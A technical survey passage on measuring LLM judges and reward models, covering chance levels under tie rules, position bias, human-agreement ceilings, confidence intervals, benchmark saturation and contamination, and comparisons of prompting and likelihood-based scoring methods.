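Judges seldom use all the scores on a scale equally often. If the five scores come up 5%, 5%, 10%, 70% and 10% of the time, two random scores match with probability 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.01 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.515. Chance level is then half of the remaining 0.485, or about 24%. A judge with 40% accuracy is therefore well above chance, even though a coin flip would be right 50% of the time.

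With four responses the effect is larger, because the right response must score strictly higher than the other three. Evenly spread scores from 1 to 5 give a chance level of 16%, and the uneven distribution above gives 8%.

Zhou and Li report an accuracy below 50% that is probably due to counting ties as wrong. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a released instruct model with preference training, got 43.8% of pairs right when it scored responses separately and 58.2% when it saw them together. The lower figure need not mean that the model prefers worse responses. For example, if ties count as wrong, a judge that ties on 30% of pairs and is right on 62.5% of the rest scores 43.75%.

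The simplest fix is to give the judge half a point for a tie between two responses. Chance level then stays at 50% however often the judge ties, and the judge in the example gets 58.75%. Malik and colleagues use the equivalent rule when a judge rates four responses. The judge gets half a point if the right response shares the top rating with one other, a third of a point if it shares it with two others, and a quarter if all four tie, which keeps chance level at 25%.

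When a paper counts ties as wrong and reports the tie rate, chance level is (1 − tie rate) / 2. This is more accurate than the formula based on shares, because two responses to the same prompt tend to get similar scores and so tie more often than two random responses.

The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 needs its own chance level because it mainly requires every correct answer to score higher than every wrong one. With seven correct answers and three wrong ones, a random order has a 1 in 120 chance of doing this. An uninformed judge should therefore score close to zero on Ties, which puts the chance level for the six-domain average nearer 21% than 25%. *Beyond Rubrics* leaves Ties out and uses the other 1,763 prompts, so its chance level is 25%, which is another reason not to compare its scores directly with the original ones.

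### Chance levels when the judge sees both orders

Many judges favour the response in a particular position, so researchers often present each pair in both orders. They can then average the accuracy over the two orders, or count a pair as right only if both verdicts are right. The second method gives position-consistent accuracy, and its chance level depends on how one assumes an uninformed judge behaves.

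Suppose a judge ignores the content and picks the first response with probability q. To get a pair right in both orders, it must pick the first response in one order and the second in the other, which happens with probability q(1 − q). Coin flips (q = 0.5) give 25%. A judge that picks the first response 80% of the time gets 16%, and one that always picks it gets 0%. An uninformed judge can still get 50% if it is consistent. For example, a judge that always prefers the response with more commas gives the same verdict in both orders, and if commas have nothing to do with quality, that verdict is right for half the pairs.

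JudgeBench also allows ties. If one of the two verdicts on a pair is right and the other is a tie, the pair counts as right, while two ties or two contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that chooses at random among "A", "B" and "tie" gets two right verdicts 1/9 of the time and one right verdict and a tie 2/9 of the time, so it scores 33%.

Tan and colleagues nevertheless use 50% as their random baseline, and describe most of the judges fine-tuned for evaluation as performing significantly below it. Several of those judges scored between 34% and 40%, which is higher than coin flips would score under the same rule. The test was easier for the reward models in the study. They score each response once, so their verdicts cannot be inconsistent, and their chance level is 50%. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of the prompted judges.

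Averaging accuracy over the two orders avoids the problem. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 40% of pairs, wrong in both on 30%, and right in only one on 30%. Its position-consistent accuracy is 40%, which has no clear chance level. Its average accuracy is 40% plus half of 30%, or 55%, and the chance level is 50% whatever the judge's position bias. A good report gives both numbers, because a judge whose verdict often changes with the order may be unusable for single verdicts even if its average accuracy is respectable.

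| Scoring rule | Uninformed judge | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one of two | Coin flip | 50% |
| Pick one of four | Random pick | 25% |
| Scores from 1 to 5, ties wrong, two responses | Even use of the scale | 40% |
| Scores from 1 to 5, ties wrong, two responses | 70% of scores the same | 24% |
| Scores from 1 to 5, ties wrong, four responses | Even use of the scale | 16% |
| Scores, ties share the point | Any distribution | 50% for two, 25% for four |
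| Right in both orders | Independent coin flips | 25% |
| Right in both orders | Always picks the first | 0% |
| Right in both orders | Consistent but irrelevant preference | 50% |

### Simple rules that do better than guessing

A judge can beat chance level without evaluating anything if the right responses share some obvious feature. In RewardBench's Safety section, for example, the better response is a refusal in 490 of the 740 pairs, so a judge that always prefers refusals scores 66%. In RewardBench 2, each Safety prompt comes with one response that declines, at least in part, and three that comply. A judge that always picked the least compliant response would get nearly all of these prompts right.

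Length can work in the same way. PPE's correctness results include a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably prefers the longer response. It scored 31% on the programming pairs. If few pairs tie on length, always choosing the shorter response would score about 69%, higher than all but one of the 15 reward models and prompted judges in the same table.

An instruction-only judge should have to score higher on a benchmark than always picking the longest response, always picking the shortest, or always picking the refusal. These baseline scores take a few minutes to calculate. They also matter when comparing the judge with a preference-trained one. Preference training often teaches a model when to refuse, so part of the trained judge's advantage on a safety section may come from favouring refusals more or less readily rather than from better judgment.

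### The ceiling from human disagreement

When labels record people's preferences, no judge can match all of them, because people disagree. For this reason, Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for older preference test sets at 60% to 70%. Zeng and colleagues cite agreement rates between annotators of 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, two earlier sources of preference labels. On LLMBar, where the label marks which response follows the instruction, experts agreed 94% of the time.

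The highest accuracy a judge can reach can be higher than the rate at which two people agree. Suppose that for every pair, a share m of people prefer the more popular response. Two random people agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², but a judge that always picks the popular response matches a random person with probability m. If the agreement rate is 66%, m is about 0.78, so this judge would score about 78%. The ceiling is 66% only if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others. Real data falls between these two cases, so the ceiling for single-annotator labels with 66% agreement is between 66% and 78%.

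The RewardBench results are consistent with a ceiling above 70%, since several reward models averaged about 75% on the older preference sets. This is only suggestive, because some reward models had trained on data from the same sources, and one of the four sets is small and probably cleaner than the rest.

To compare scores across benchmarks, one can express accuracy as a share of the distance from chance to ceiling:

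rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

A judge with 65% accuracy on a forced choice between two responses has covered 75% of the distance from chance (50%) to the ceiling if the ceiling is 70%, and 54% if it is 78%. On a benchmark with a ceiling of 94%, the same accuracy covers only 34%. The result depends heavily on a ceiling that nobody knows exactly, so the rescaled figure should accompany the raw accuracy, not replace it. A rescaled accuracy above 100% means the assumed ceiling was too low or the judge has learned the habits of these particular annotators.

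### How precise a score is

For accuracy p on n independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

An accuracy of 65% on 500 pairs has a standard error of 0.0213, so the 95% interval is plus or minus 4.2 points. It runs from about 61% to 69%, which is clearly above 50%. If the ceiling is 70%, rescaling widens the interval to plus or minus 21 points.

| Benchmark or part | Pairs or prompts | Margin at 65% accuracy |
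|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, coding | 42 | ±14 points |
| LLMBar, ordinary pairs | 100 | ±9 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | 160 | ±7 |
| JudgeBench, all | 350 | ±5 |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 | ±3 |
| PPE, votes | 16,038 | ±0.7 |

The margin of error for RM-Bench is based on the number of prompts because the nine comparisons for each prompt involve the same facts and the same error. Treating all 11,943 comparisons as independent would make the result look far more precise than it is. The same applies to the correctness part of PPE, which has five pairs per prompt, and to IF-RewardBench, which has about eleven per instruction. A safe method is to draw whole prompts at random with replacement a thousand times, recalculate the score each time, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

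Measuring the gap between a preference-trained judge and an instruction-only judge takes more data than showing that a judge beats chance. When both have evaluated the same pairs, only the pairs where exactly one is right affect the gap. Suppose that out of 500 pairs, the preference-trained judge alone is right on 60 and the instruction-only judge alone is right on 40. The gap is 4 points, with a margin of error of about 3.9, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate samples would widen the margin to 5.9, and the gap would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

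In the tests of Tülu 2, the checkpoints with and without DPO differed by 0 to 3 points. If two checkpoints choose different answers on 20% of pairs, a study needs about 1,700 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points. LLMBar and JudgeBench are too small for that. PPE has enough votes, and they are also the most direct measure of what people prefer.

### Saturation and contamination

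A benchmark is saturated when the best judges score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Parts of RewardBench were saturated early. In its first results, in 2024, one reward model scored 99.4% on Chat. Later that year, Tan and colleagues noted scores of up to 97% on the reasoning pairs. Frick and colleagues found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results when used for RLHF.

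When RewardBench 2 came out in June 2025, models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The best average was 84.1%, with 98.4% on Focus and 66.3% on precise instruction following. By March 2026, Wen and colleagues described both LLMBar and RewardBench 2 as approaching saturation. However, their comparison seems to cover only the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, and they converted it to pairwise accuracy, which is always at least as high as accuracy at picking the best of four responses. For example, a judge that prefers the right response to each wrong one 90% of the time, with independent errors, picks the right one among four only 73% of the time. Scores in the original format therefore still have some room to rise. The best model on IF-RewardBench reached a correlation of 0.609, compared with 0.755 for humans, so IF-RewardBench is the better choice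 for testing strong judges on instruction following.

Saturation is less of a problem for weak judges. An instruction-only model with 7 or 8 billion parameters may score close to chance on a benchmark that the strongest models have nearly solved, so the benchmark can still show whether the model improves. But if the weak judge is compared with a model that scores near the maximum, the gap between them looks smaller than it is, because the stronger model's score has little room to rise.

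Contamination means that a model saw the test material during training. Tan and colleagues think it explains the high scores on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, because the mathematics problems come from PRM800K, which many developers use to train reward models. RM-Bench and the correctness part of PPE also take prompts from public tests with published answers. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 were previously unreleased questions from real users, but models trained after its publication may have seen them. Researchers can reduce this risk for the PPE votes by collecting a new set from Chatbot Arena at any time.

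When comparing checkpoints of one model, the effect of contamination depends on the training stage where it happened. Test material in the pretraining or SFT data reaches both the instruction-only checkpoint and the preference-trained one, so it raises both scores and may leave the gap between them roughly unchanged. Test pairs in the preference data help only the preference-trained checkpoint, so they exaggerate the gap. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 data is public, so a researcher can search each stage's data for the benchmark's prompts and remove any matches from the test before scoring.

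## Asking the model which response is better

The way a language model is asked to compare two responses can change a small model's accuracy by 20 percentage points. If token probabilities are available, the best-supported default for a small model is to evaluate each response separately, without written reasoning, and to compare the answers' token probabilities instead of the answers themselves. Most of the evidence comes from released instruct models with preference training, so it is a better guide to which method to use than to how accurate a judge with only instruction tuning will be.

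### Five methods and one worked pair

In a direct choice, the prompt contains the user's request and both responses, labelled A and B, and ends with an instruction such as "Answer with the letter of the better response". The judge's preference for A is

P(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

where p(A) and p(B) are the probabilities of the two letters as the next token. This method's typical failure is that the judge favours one position whatever the responses say.

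A written comparison uses the same prompt but asks for an explanation before the letter. This lets the model check facts or work through a calculation first, but the verdict then depends on whichever explanation it happened to write. After the explanation, one letter often has a probability near 1, which hides how close the decision was. Some answers also end without a usable letter, so the user needs a rule for handling them.

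For a numerical score, the model sees one response at a time and rates it, for example from 1 to 5. The response with the higher score is preferred. The order of the responses no longer matters, but ties are common.

The expected score uses the same prompt but averages over the probabilities of all the score tokens:

expected score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

The five probabilities should first be rescaled to add up to one. This breaks most ties but requires token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. A scale that stops at 9 is convenient because every score is a single digit.

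For the Yes-probability score, the model sees one response and a question such as whether it is helpful and correct, with an instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No". The score is

p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

This is the expected score on a scale with only two points, 0 and 1. Its typical failure is sensitivity to the question, since one short sentence has to cover everything that makes a response good. If the model is more likely to start its answer with another word, the score also depends on the small probabilities left for Yes and No, so it helps to check that p(Yes) and p(No) add up to nearly one.

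The table applies the methods to the warm and blunt replies to the user who is panicking about a presentation, with invented numbers.

| Method | Warm reply | Blunt reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice, warm reply first | p(A) = 0.70 | p(B) = 0.20 | Warm (78%) |
| Direct choice, blunt reply first | p(B) = 0.36 | p(A) = 0.54 | Blunt (60%) |
| Written comparison, warm reply first | p(A) = 0.98 | p(B) = 0.02 | Warm (98%) |
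| Written comparison, blunt reply first | p(B) = 0.04 | p(A) = 0.96 | Blunt (96%) |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Expected score | 4.2 | 3.8 | Warm |
| "Yes" or "No", word only | Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Yes-probability | 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80 | 0.66 / 0.90 = 0.73 | Warm |

In the direct choice, the judge answers "A" in both orders, so its two verdicts contradict each other. Its average preference for the warm reply is still (0.78 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.59. The written comparisons also contradict each other, but each verdict is nearly certain, and their average of 0.51 gives almost no information about which reply the judge prefers.

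The scores tie because 4 is the most likely number for both replies. For the warm reply, the probabilities of 3, 4 and 5 are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, which gives an expected score of 4.2. For the blunt reply they are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, which gives 3.8.

### What probabilities add

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared most of these methods on RewardBench, using a scale from 1 to 9. They ran every direct choice with the two responses in both orders. A tie earned half a point, so chance is 50% throughout. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-4o had preference training, while the training of Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 is undisclosed.

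| Method | Written reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, letter only | No | 58.9% | 53.8% | 89.7% |
| A or B, letter only | Yes | 68.9% | 56.3% | 88.4% |
| A or B, probabilities | No | 68.6% | 59.1% | 90.5% |
| A or B, probabilities | Yes | 74.2% | 63.9% | 88.6% |
| Separate scores, number only | No | 72.2% | 62.7% | 84.0% |
| Separate scores, number only | Yes | 69.6% | 60.4% | 85.1% |
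| Separate scores, expected score | No | 79.3% | 72.1% | 88.0% |
| Separate scores, expected score | Yes | 72.7% | 63.8% | 87.4% |

For the two small models, the expected score without reasoning was the most accurate of these methods, and the bare letter without reasoning was the least accurate. The difference was 20 points for Llama and 18 for Mistral, far more than the 0 to 3 points that DPO added in the tests of Tülu 2. GPT-4o did best with a direct choice, and its accuracy varied by less than 7 points across the methods. A study that gives a weak judge an unsuitable prompt could therefore easily blame a lack of preference training for errors caused by the method.

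Nearly all of Llama's gain from expected scores came from breaking ties. Without reasoning, its most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, and on those pairs the expected score picked the better response 69% of the time. A tie earns half credit, so breaking these ties added 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or 6.7 points, of the total 7.1-point gain. A finer scale helped less. With 99 possible scores, Llama still tied on 24% of pairs, and GPT-4o's tie rate rose from 17% to 20%.

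### Accuracy with Yes-probabilities

Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of the Yes-probability score in *IPO*, whose full title describes a language model as "secretly a preference classifier". They tested eight small released instruct models on RewardBench and compared the method with scoring responses out of five, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The averages cover chat, code, maths and safety. The table also includes an average without maths, calculated from the published category scores, and the training each developer describes.

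| Model | Preference training | Yes-probability | Yes-probability without maths | Score out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Probably not | 78.1% | 72.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Yes | 77.7% | 84.9% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Yes | 76.9% | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini Instruct | Yes | 73.9% | 68.8% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Yes | 71.5% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
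| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Yes | 69.1% | 73.8% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | Yes | 68.5% | 75.8% | 29.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | 59.9% | 49.3% | 18.2% |

Garg and colleagues note that the scores often tied, and they evidently counted ties as wrong, which lowers the chance level. The low figures in the last column therefore do not mean that the models preferred the worse responses. Mistral got only 1.6% of the coding pairs right with scores. If there had been no ties, reversing its verdicts would have made it 98% accurate, so nearly all of those pairs must have ended in ties or unreadable answers. Llama 3 8B appears to gain 37 points from Yes-probabilities. When Wang and colleagues gave half a point for ties, Llama 3.1 8B gained only 7 points from using probabilities instead of whole numbers. The models and prompts differ, but the treatment of ties probably explains most of the difference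 between the two columns.

Mistral, the only model that is probably instruction-only, has the highest average, but it ranks fourth of the eight without the maths pairs, where it scored 96.2%. Its pretrained version scored 98.0% on those pairs, and the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B scored 23.5%. Small models from 2023 and 2024 could not check competition mathematics well enough to score above 95%, and a judge that could not follow the solutions would score about 50%, not 23.5%. More likely, the models reacted to style or length, since people wrote the right solutions in these pairs and a language model wrote the wrong ones. On the maths part of RM-Bench, where right and wrong responses differ by a small error, Mistral scored 52.1% with the same method.

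Mistral's results on LLMBar, which is part of RewardBench, are more informative. Across the five subsets, it judged 269 of 419 pairs correctly, or 64%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The pretrained Mistral got 53%. In many LLMBar pairs the wrong response is more polished, so a preference for good style can't easily explain the 64% score. This is some of the best published evidence that supervised fine-tuning alone can produce a judge that beats chance, though Mistral never fully documented the model's training.

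Instruct models beat their base versions in most of Garg and colleagues' results, but not as consistently as the paper says. They tested six pairs of models on 23 subsets each. The instruct version scored higher in 104 of the 138 comparisons, the base version scored higher in 27, and 7 were ties. Base models often did better on code, and Llama 3 8B fell from 77% to 55% on maths after post-training. The largest gains were on refusals of dangerous or offensive requests, where Mistral rose from 45% to 86% and 97%. For the five models other than Mistral, these comparisons combine the effects of SFT and preference training.

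### How the prompts were chosen

Garg and colleagues used a different question for each category. The chat prompt asks whether the response is helpful and correct, and the code prompt asks whether the code works and meets the requirements. They had a GPT model write a pool of prompts, tried them on 50 examples per category, and kept the most accurate. The examples came from RewardBench, and nothing in the paper indicates that they were removed from the final test, so the published accuracies are not clean test results. They selected the prompts using Llama 1B Instruct, so that model probably benefited most.

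Knowing the category matters more than the overlap. Giving Qwen2.5 7B Instruct prompts from randomly chosen categories lowered its average from 77.7% to 58.4%.

| Category | Right prompt | Randomly chosen prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 78.3% | 73.2% |
| Code | 83.1% | 81.0% |
| Maths | 56.2% | 21.5% |
| Safety | 93.2% | 57.9% |

The safety prompts also hint at the better response. Both describe the response as a refusal, which doesn't fit a response that complies with the request. In two-thirds of RewardBench's safety pairs, the refusal is the better response. A judge without this hint would probably score lower, and the chat figure is a better guide to ordinary use.

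Even the chat figure cannot be compared with the RewardBench leaderboard. It is a plain average over eleven subsets from the Chat and Chat Hard sections. The percentages for three of them are consistent only with 805 pairs each, more than twice the size of RewardBench's entire Chat section, so these subsets seem to come from a version without the benchmark's manual filtering.

In the first version of the paper, Garg and colleagues list the need to know the category in advance as a limitation. They did not ask the open models to choose the better of two responses directly, because of position bias. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, they compare yes-probabilities with direct-choice results from the RewardBench leaderboard. Yes-probabilities averaged 82.6% and direct choice 80.9%, but direct choice did better on maths, by 73.4% to 59.5%, perhaps because errors are easier to spot when two solutions are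 side by side.

A fair test of an instruction-only judge would use one general prompt for all comparisons, or prompts chosen using pairs from a different dataset. If the judge will need a different prompt for each category in practice, the test should include the system that assigns the categories, so that the results reflect its mistakes.

### Order effects

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) measures how much a judge's verdict depends on the order of the responses by presenting every pair in both orders. The swap-flip rate is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same position both times. A judge that chose at random would have a rate of 50%. On 1,200 pairs of summaries, with no option to call a tie, the rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

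If the judge may also answer "equal", there are four outcomes to report: it picks the same response twice, picks the same position twice, answers "equal" once, or answers "equal" twice. Answering "equal" more often can lower the flip rate, so the flip rate alone can make an indecisive judge look reliable.

The flip rate also does not show which position the judge favours. Many studies have found a preference for the first response, but some judges prefer the second. In *BayesJudge (2026)*, a study of how to estimate judges' biases, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unstable verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries. It picked whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever came first on only one. GPT-4o mini also favoured the second response, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so more weakly. Evaluators therefore have to measure the direction for each judge, and probably for each prompt.

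Averaging the results from both orders prevents either response from benefiting from its position. Averaging the probabilities works better than averaging the letters. In the worked example, the letters contradict each other and give a tie, while the averaged probabilities still favour the warm reply. In the results above, Llama 3.1 8B without reasoning got 58.9% with letters and 68.6% with probabilities. Presenting each pair once in a random order takes half as many model calls and removes the bias from an average over many pairs, but individual verdicts remain unreliable.

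Averaging does not restore the information that position bias hides. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, model the chance that a judge picks a response as sigmoid(gx + b) when it comes first and sigmoid(gx − b) when it comes second. Here x is how much better the response is than the other, g is the judge's sensitivity to quality and b is its position bias. Let D be the judge's net preference for the first position when the responses are equally good, that is, the share of times it picks the first minus the share of times it picks the second. For responses of similar quality, the averaged verdicts respond to quality as if the judge's sensitivity were only

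g × (1 − D²)

A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so averaging its verdicts over both orders retains 36% of its sensitivity. Suppose an unbiased judge would pick the better response 62% of the time. The biased judge would pick it 94% of the time when it comes first and 15% when it comes second, for an average of 55%. If the exact probabilities are available, this average still favors the better response. If only letters are available, the judge will usually pick the first position in both orders, and the user learns nothing about the pair. In the study's real data, averaging left Llama-4-Scout with 54% of the sensitivity it showed when the analysis accounted for position. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first response more than 99% of the time, so swapping the order could recover very little sensitivity.

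Averaging also leaves any bias that has nothing to do with order, such as a taste for long responses.

Direct choices can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) discuss this problem in *Aligning with Human Judgement* for judges that rank many texts. Comparing four responses in every pairing and both orders takes twelve calls and may still not produce a ranking, while scoring each response separately takes four calls and always produces one.

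### Prompt and scale design

Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, tested 4,480 judge configurations against votes from Chatbot Arena. The configurations combined 80 prompts, seven open chat models and four temperatures (settings for how random the output is), and showed the two responses in either one order or both. All seven models, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, had preference training. The researchers ran every configuration on 400 instructions and looked at which choices were most common among the 100 best configurations.

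The choice of model mattered most, but the output format mattered almost as much, especially for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In the best format, the judge scored each response from 0 to 10 in a single answer. This worked better than a single letter, a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", a single preference number, or scores on five criteria. Averaging the results over both orders of the responses helped, and higher temperatures hurt. Including an example judgment in the prompt helped large models but hurt small ones, and requiring JSON output made little difference. Asking the judge for an explanation, or for its own answer to the user's question, made the results worse.

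These findings do not conflict with the case for separate scores. Salinas and colleagues tested only formats that show both responses together, and they used the written output, not the probabilities. When Wang and colleagues used only the written numbers from Llama 3.1 8B without reasoning, scoring both responses together beat scoring them separately, 75.2% to 72.2%. With expected scores, separate scoring did better, 79.3% to 76.8%.

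Tuning has limits. On 3,000 test instructions, the best configuration for a model under 10 billion parameters agreed with the voters 45% of the time. That is only 3 points better than always choosing the longer response, which would agree 42% of the time. A random verdict would agree 33% of the time, because the votes included ties.

Scores also depend on which end of the scale means good. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested what happens when 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor. They subtracted each reversed score from 6 to make it comparable with an ordinary one, and ran the ordinary scale twice to measure random variation. On summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when they repeated the ordinary scale, but only 80.8% when they reversed it, so the reversal lowered agreement by about 17 points. For GPT-5.4, agreement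 fell only from 86.2% to 81.9%.

Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the scale reduced agreement in 34 of 35 cases, and by more than 2 points in 30. Averaging an ordinary and a reversed score improved accuracy in 17 of 21 cases on the benchmarks with labelled pairs. However, when Kim and colleagues compared this mixed average with averages of two ordinary scores and of two reversed scores, it did not clearly beat both in any of 20 cases. Much of the benefit probably comes from having a second score, which allows half points and so breaks ties. There is little reason to mix directions routinely, but trying both on a small labelled sample can show whether one works better for the judge.

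Scoring each response separately avoids effects from the order of the responses, but the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores can still matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges favour options in certain positions of a list, and that these positions differ between models. Averaging over ten balanced orders removed this bias. Compared with asking ten times in the usual order, averaging over balanced orders clearly improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 cases and never clearly reduced it.

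### Written reasoning and repeated sampling

For small models, whether reasoning helps depends on the method. In the results above, it raised the accuracy of both Llama and Mistral when they chose a letter, but lowered it when they scored each response separately. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the model concentrating its probability on fewer scores after reasoning. When Llama wrote an explanation first, the average standard deviation of its scores fell from 10% to 6% of the scale, so the expected score gave less information beyond the most likely score.

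Reasoning should help most when the judge has to solve a problem to know which response is right, as on JudgeBench. In *RTLC* (Research, Teach-to-Learn, Critique), Morandi (2026) tested a staged prompt on this benchmark. Under this prompt, the judge must study the material, explain the topic to someone unfamiliar with it, look for gaps in the explanation and simplify it before giving a verdict. The judge does this ten times with some randomness, then receives all ten answers, lists their strengths and weaknesses, and gives a final verdict. The judge was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had preference training, and the test used the 350 response pairs written by GPT-4o.

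| Method | Accuracy | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Letter only, no reasoning | 64.6% | |
| One answer with the teaching prompt | 74.0% | +9.4 points |
| Majority vote of ten such answers | 77.7% | +3.7 |
| Final verdict after comparing the ten | 78.6% | +0.9 |

The baseline prompt allowed only a single-letter answer, so the 9.4-point gain combines the effect of the teaching method with the effect of allowing any reasoning. Morandi compared the teaching prompt with a plain instruction to think step by step, but only on 50 pairs. The teaching prompt scored 3 to 7 points higher than the alternatives, which is within the margin of error for a sample that small. Ordinary reasoning might therefore produce most of the gain.

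The vote adds little because the ten answers tend to share their mistakes. If each were independently right 74% of the time, a majority vote would be right about 94% of the time instead of 77.7%. Repeated sampling can remove random errors, but not errors that appear in every sample, such as a factual mistake or a bias toward long responses. It is also useful for scoring when a service does not provide token probabilities, because the average of several sampled scores approximates the expected score.

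The evidence for the final comparison is weak. A gain of 0.9 points is three pairs out of 350. Morandi also reports that the final verdict differed from the vote on 24 pairs and was right on 18 of them. That would be a net gain of 12 pairs, or 3.4 points, which does not match the table. The paper's claim that the full method produces 47 times as much output as the baseline does not fit the token counts either. The baseline wrote about 5 tokens per pair and the full method about 6,500, which is 1,300 times as many.

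A stronger model can score higher than this with an ordinary prompt. Kim and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B reason in writing and then score each response once, and it got 87.9% on a larger set of 620 JudgeBench pairs. The two test sets differ, but the result suggests trying a stronger model before adding ten samples and a critique. Nobody appears to have tested the staged prompt on an instruction-only model, and Morandi warns that smaller models often fail to follow its four steps.

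## Ranking responses by how probable the model finds them

A language model assigns a probability to every token of a response, so a user can rank two responses by treating the more probable one as better. This takes one pass over each response and needs no prompt about quality, so it can be used even with a pretrained model that cannot follow instructions. With models that have had only instruction tuning, however, the rankings have mostly been close to chance, and on some datasets well below it. In a 2025 study, a version of the method matched trained reward models, but the study used a released instruct model that had also had preference training, and the scoring gave most of the weight to the first tokens.

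### Summing and averaging

The response likelihood is the product of the token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, the same sum that SFT raises for example answers. Every token has a probability below 1 and therefore adds a negative number, so a longer response usually gets a lower total. Dividing by the number of tokens removes that penalty but can reverse the ranking:

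| Response | Tokens | Probability of each token | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 0.5 | −13.9 | −0.69 |
| Long | 60 | 0.6 | −30.6 | −0.51 |

The short response has the higher sum and the long one has the higher average. The sums differ by 16.8, which makes the short response about 20 million times as probable, even though the long one's tokens were easier to predict on average.

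Averaging token log-probabilities instead of summing them can favor long responses, because these often contain many easily predicted tokens, such as the second half of a word, a name that has already appeared or the next number in a list. Such tokens raise the average without making the response better. Anyone testing this method should therefore report results for both the sum and the average, along with the accuracy of always choosing the longer response and of always choosing the shorter one.

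### Agreement with human labels

The clearest early test used models with no preference training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then measured how often a labeller preferred the more probable of two summaries. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model with the same settings, so many pairs were close, and two labellers agreed on only 60% to 71% of pairs. The table shows how often each method agreed with a labeller.

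| Model that wrote the summaries | Another labeller | Reward model, 6.7B | Log probability, 1.3B | Log probability, 6.7B | Longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, supervised | 68.6% | 70.8% | 58.7% | 61.9% | 54.4% |
| 6.7B, supervised | 70.8% | 69.7% | 54.5% | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B, trained with human feedback | 60.4% | 62.3% | 48.0% | 47.3% | 55.8% |
| 6.7B, supervised, news articles | 66.9% | 66.5% | 45.7% | 47.6% | 62.4% |

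The reward model agreed with a labeller about as often as another labeller did. Ranking by log probability agreed with labellers at most 62% of the time, and less than 50% of the time on two of the four sets. Always choosing the longer summary would have worked better on three of the four sets.

Part of the problem was that log probability favoured the shorter summary in 64% to 74% of pairs, while labellers tended to prefer the longer one. It also tended to favour the summary that copied more of the original text, probably because copied phrases are easy to predict. Using a larger model did not reliably help, and the two sizes picked the same summary in 87% to 93% of pairs. By contrast, Tülu 2 gained almost 20 points as a prompted judge between 7 and 70 billion parameters, although that is a much wider range of sizes.

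Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons why likelihood is a poor guide to quality. Training to imitate text does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also pushes the model to assign probability to every human example, including bad ones.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar result in a broader test on conversations and questions. It sampled 1,000 pairs from each of several preference datasets and checked whether models gave the preferred response the higher likelihood. The models included Tülu 2 7B with and without DPO, so the results also show what preference training adds. Chance is 50% for every dataset in the table.

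| Dataset | SFT, sum | SFT, average | SFT + DPO, sum | SFT + DPO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data (test set) | 46.7% | 51.8% | 46.1% | 51.4% |
| AlpacaFarm, without ties | 41.9% | 53.2% | 42.1% | 53.4% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (test set) | 23.4% | 44.4% | 23.4% | 45.3% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 77.8% | 94.3% | 77.7% | 94.4% |

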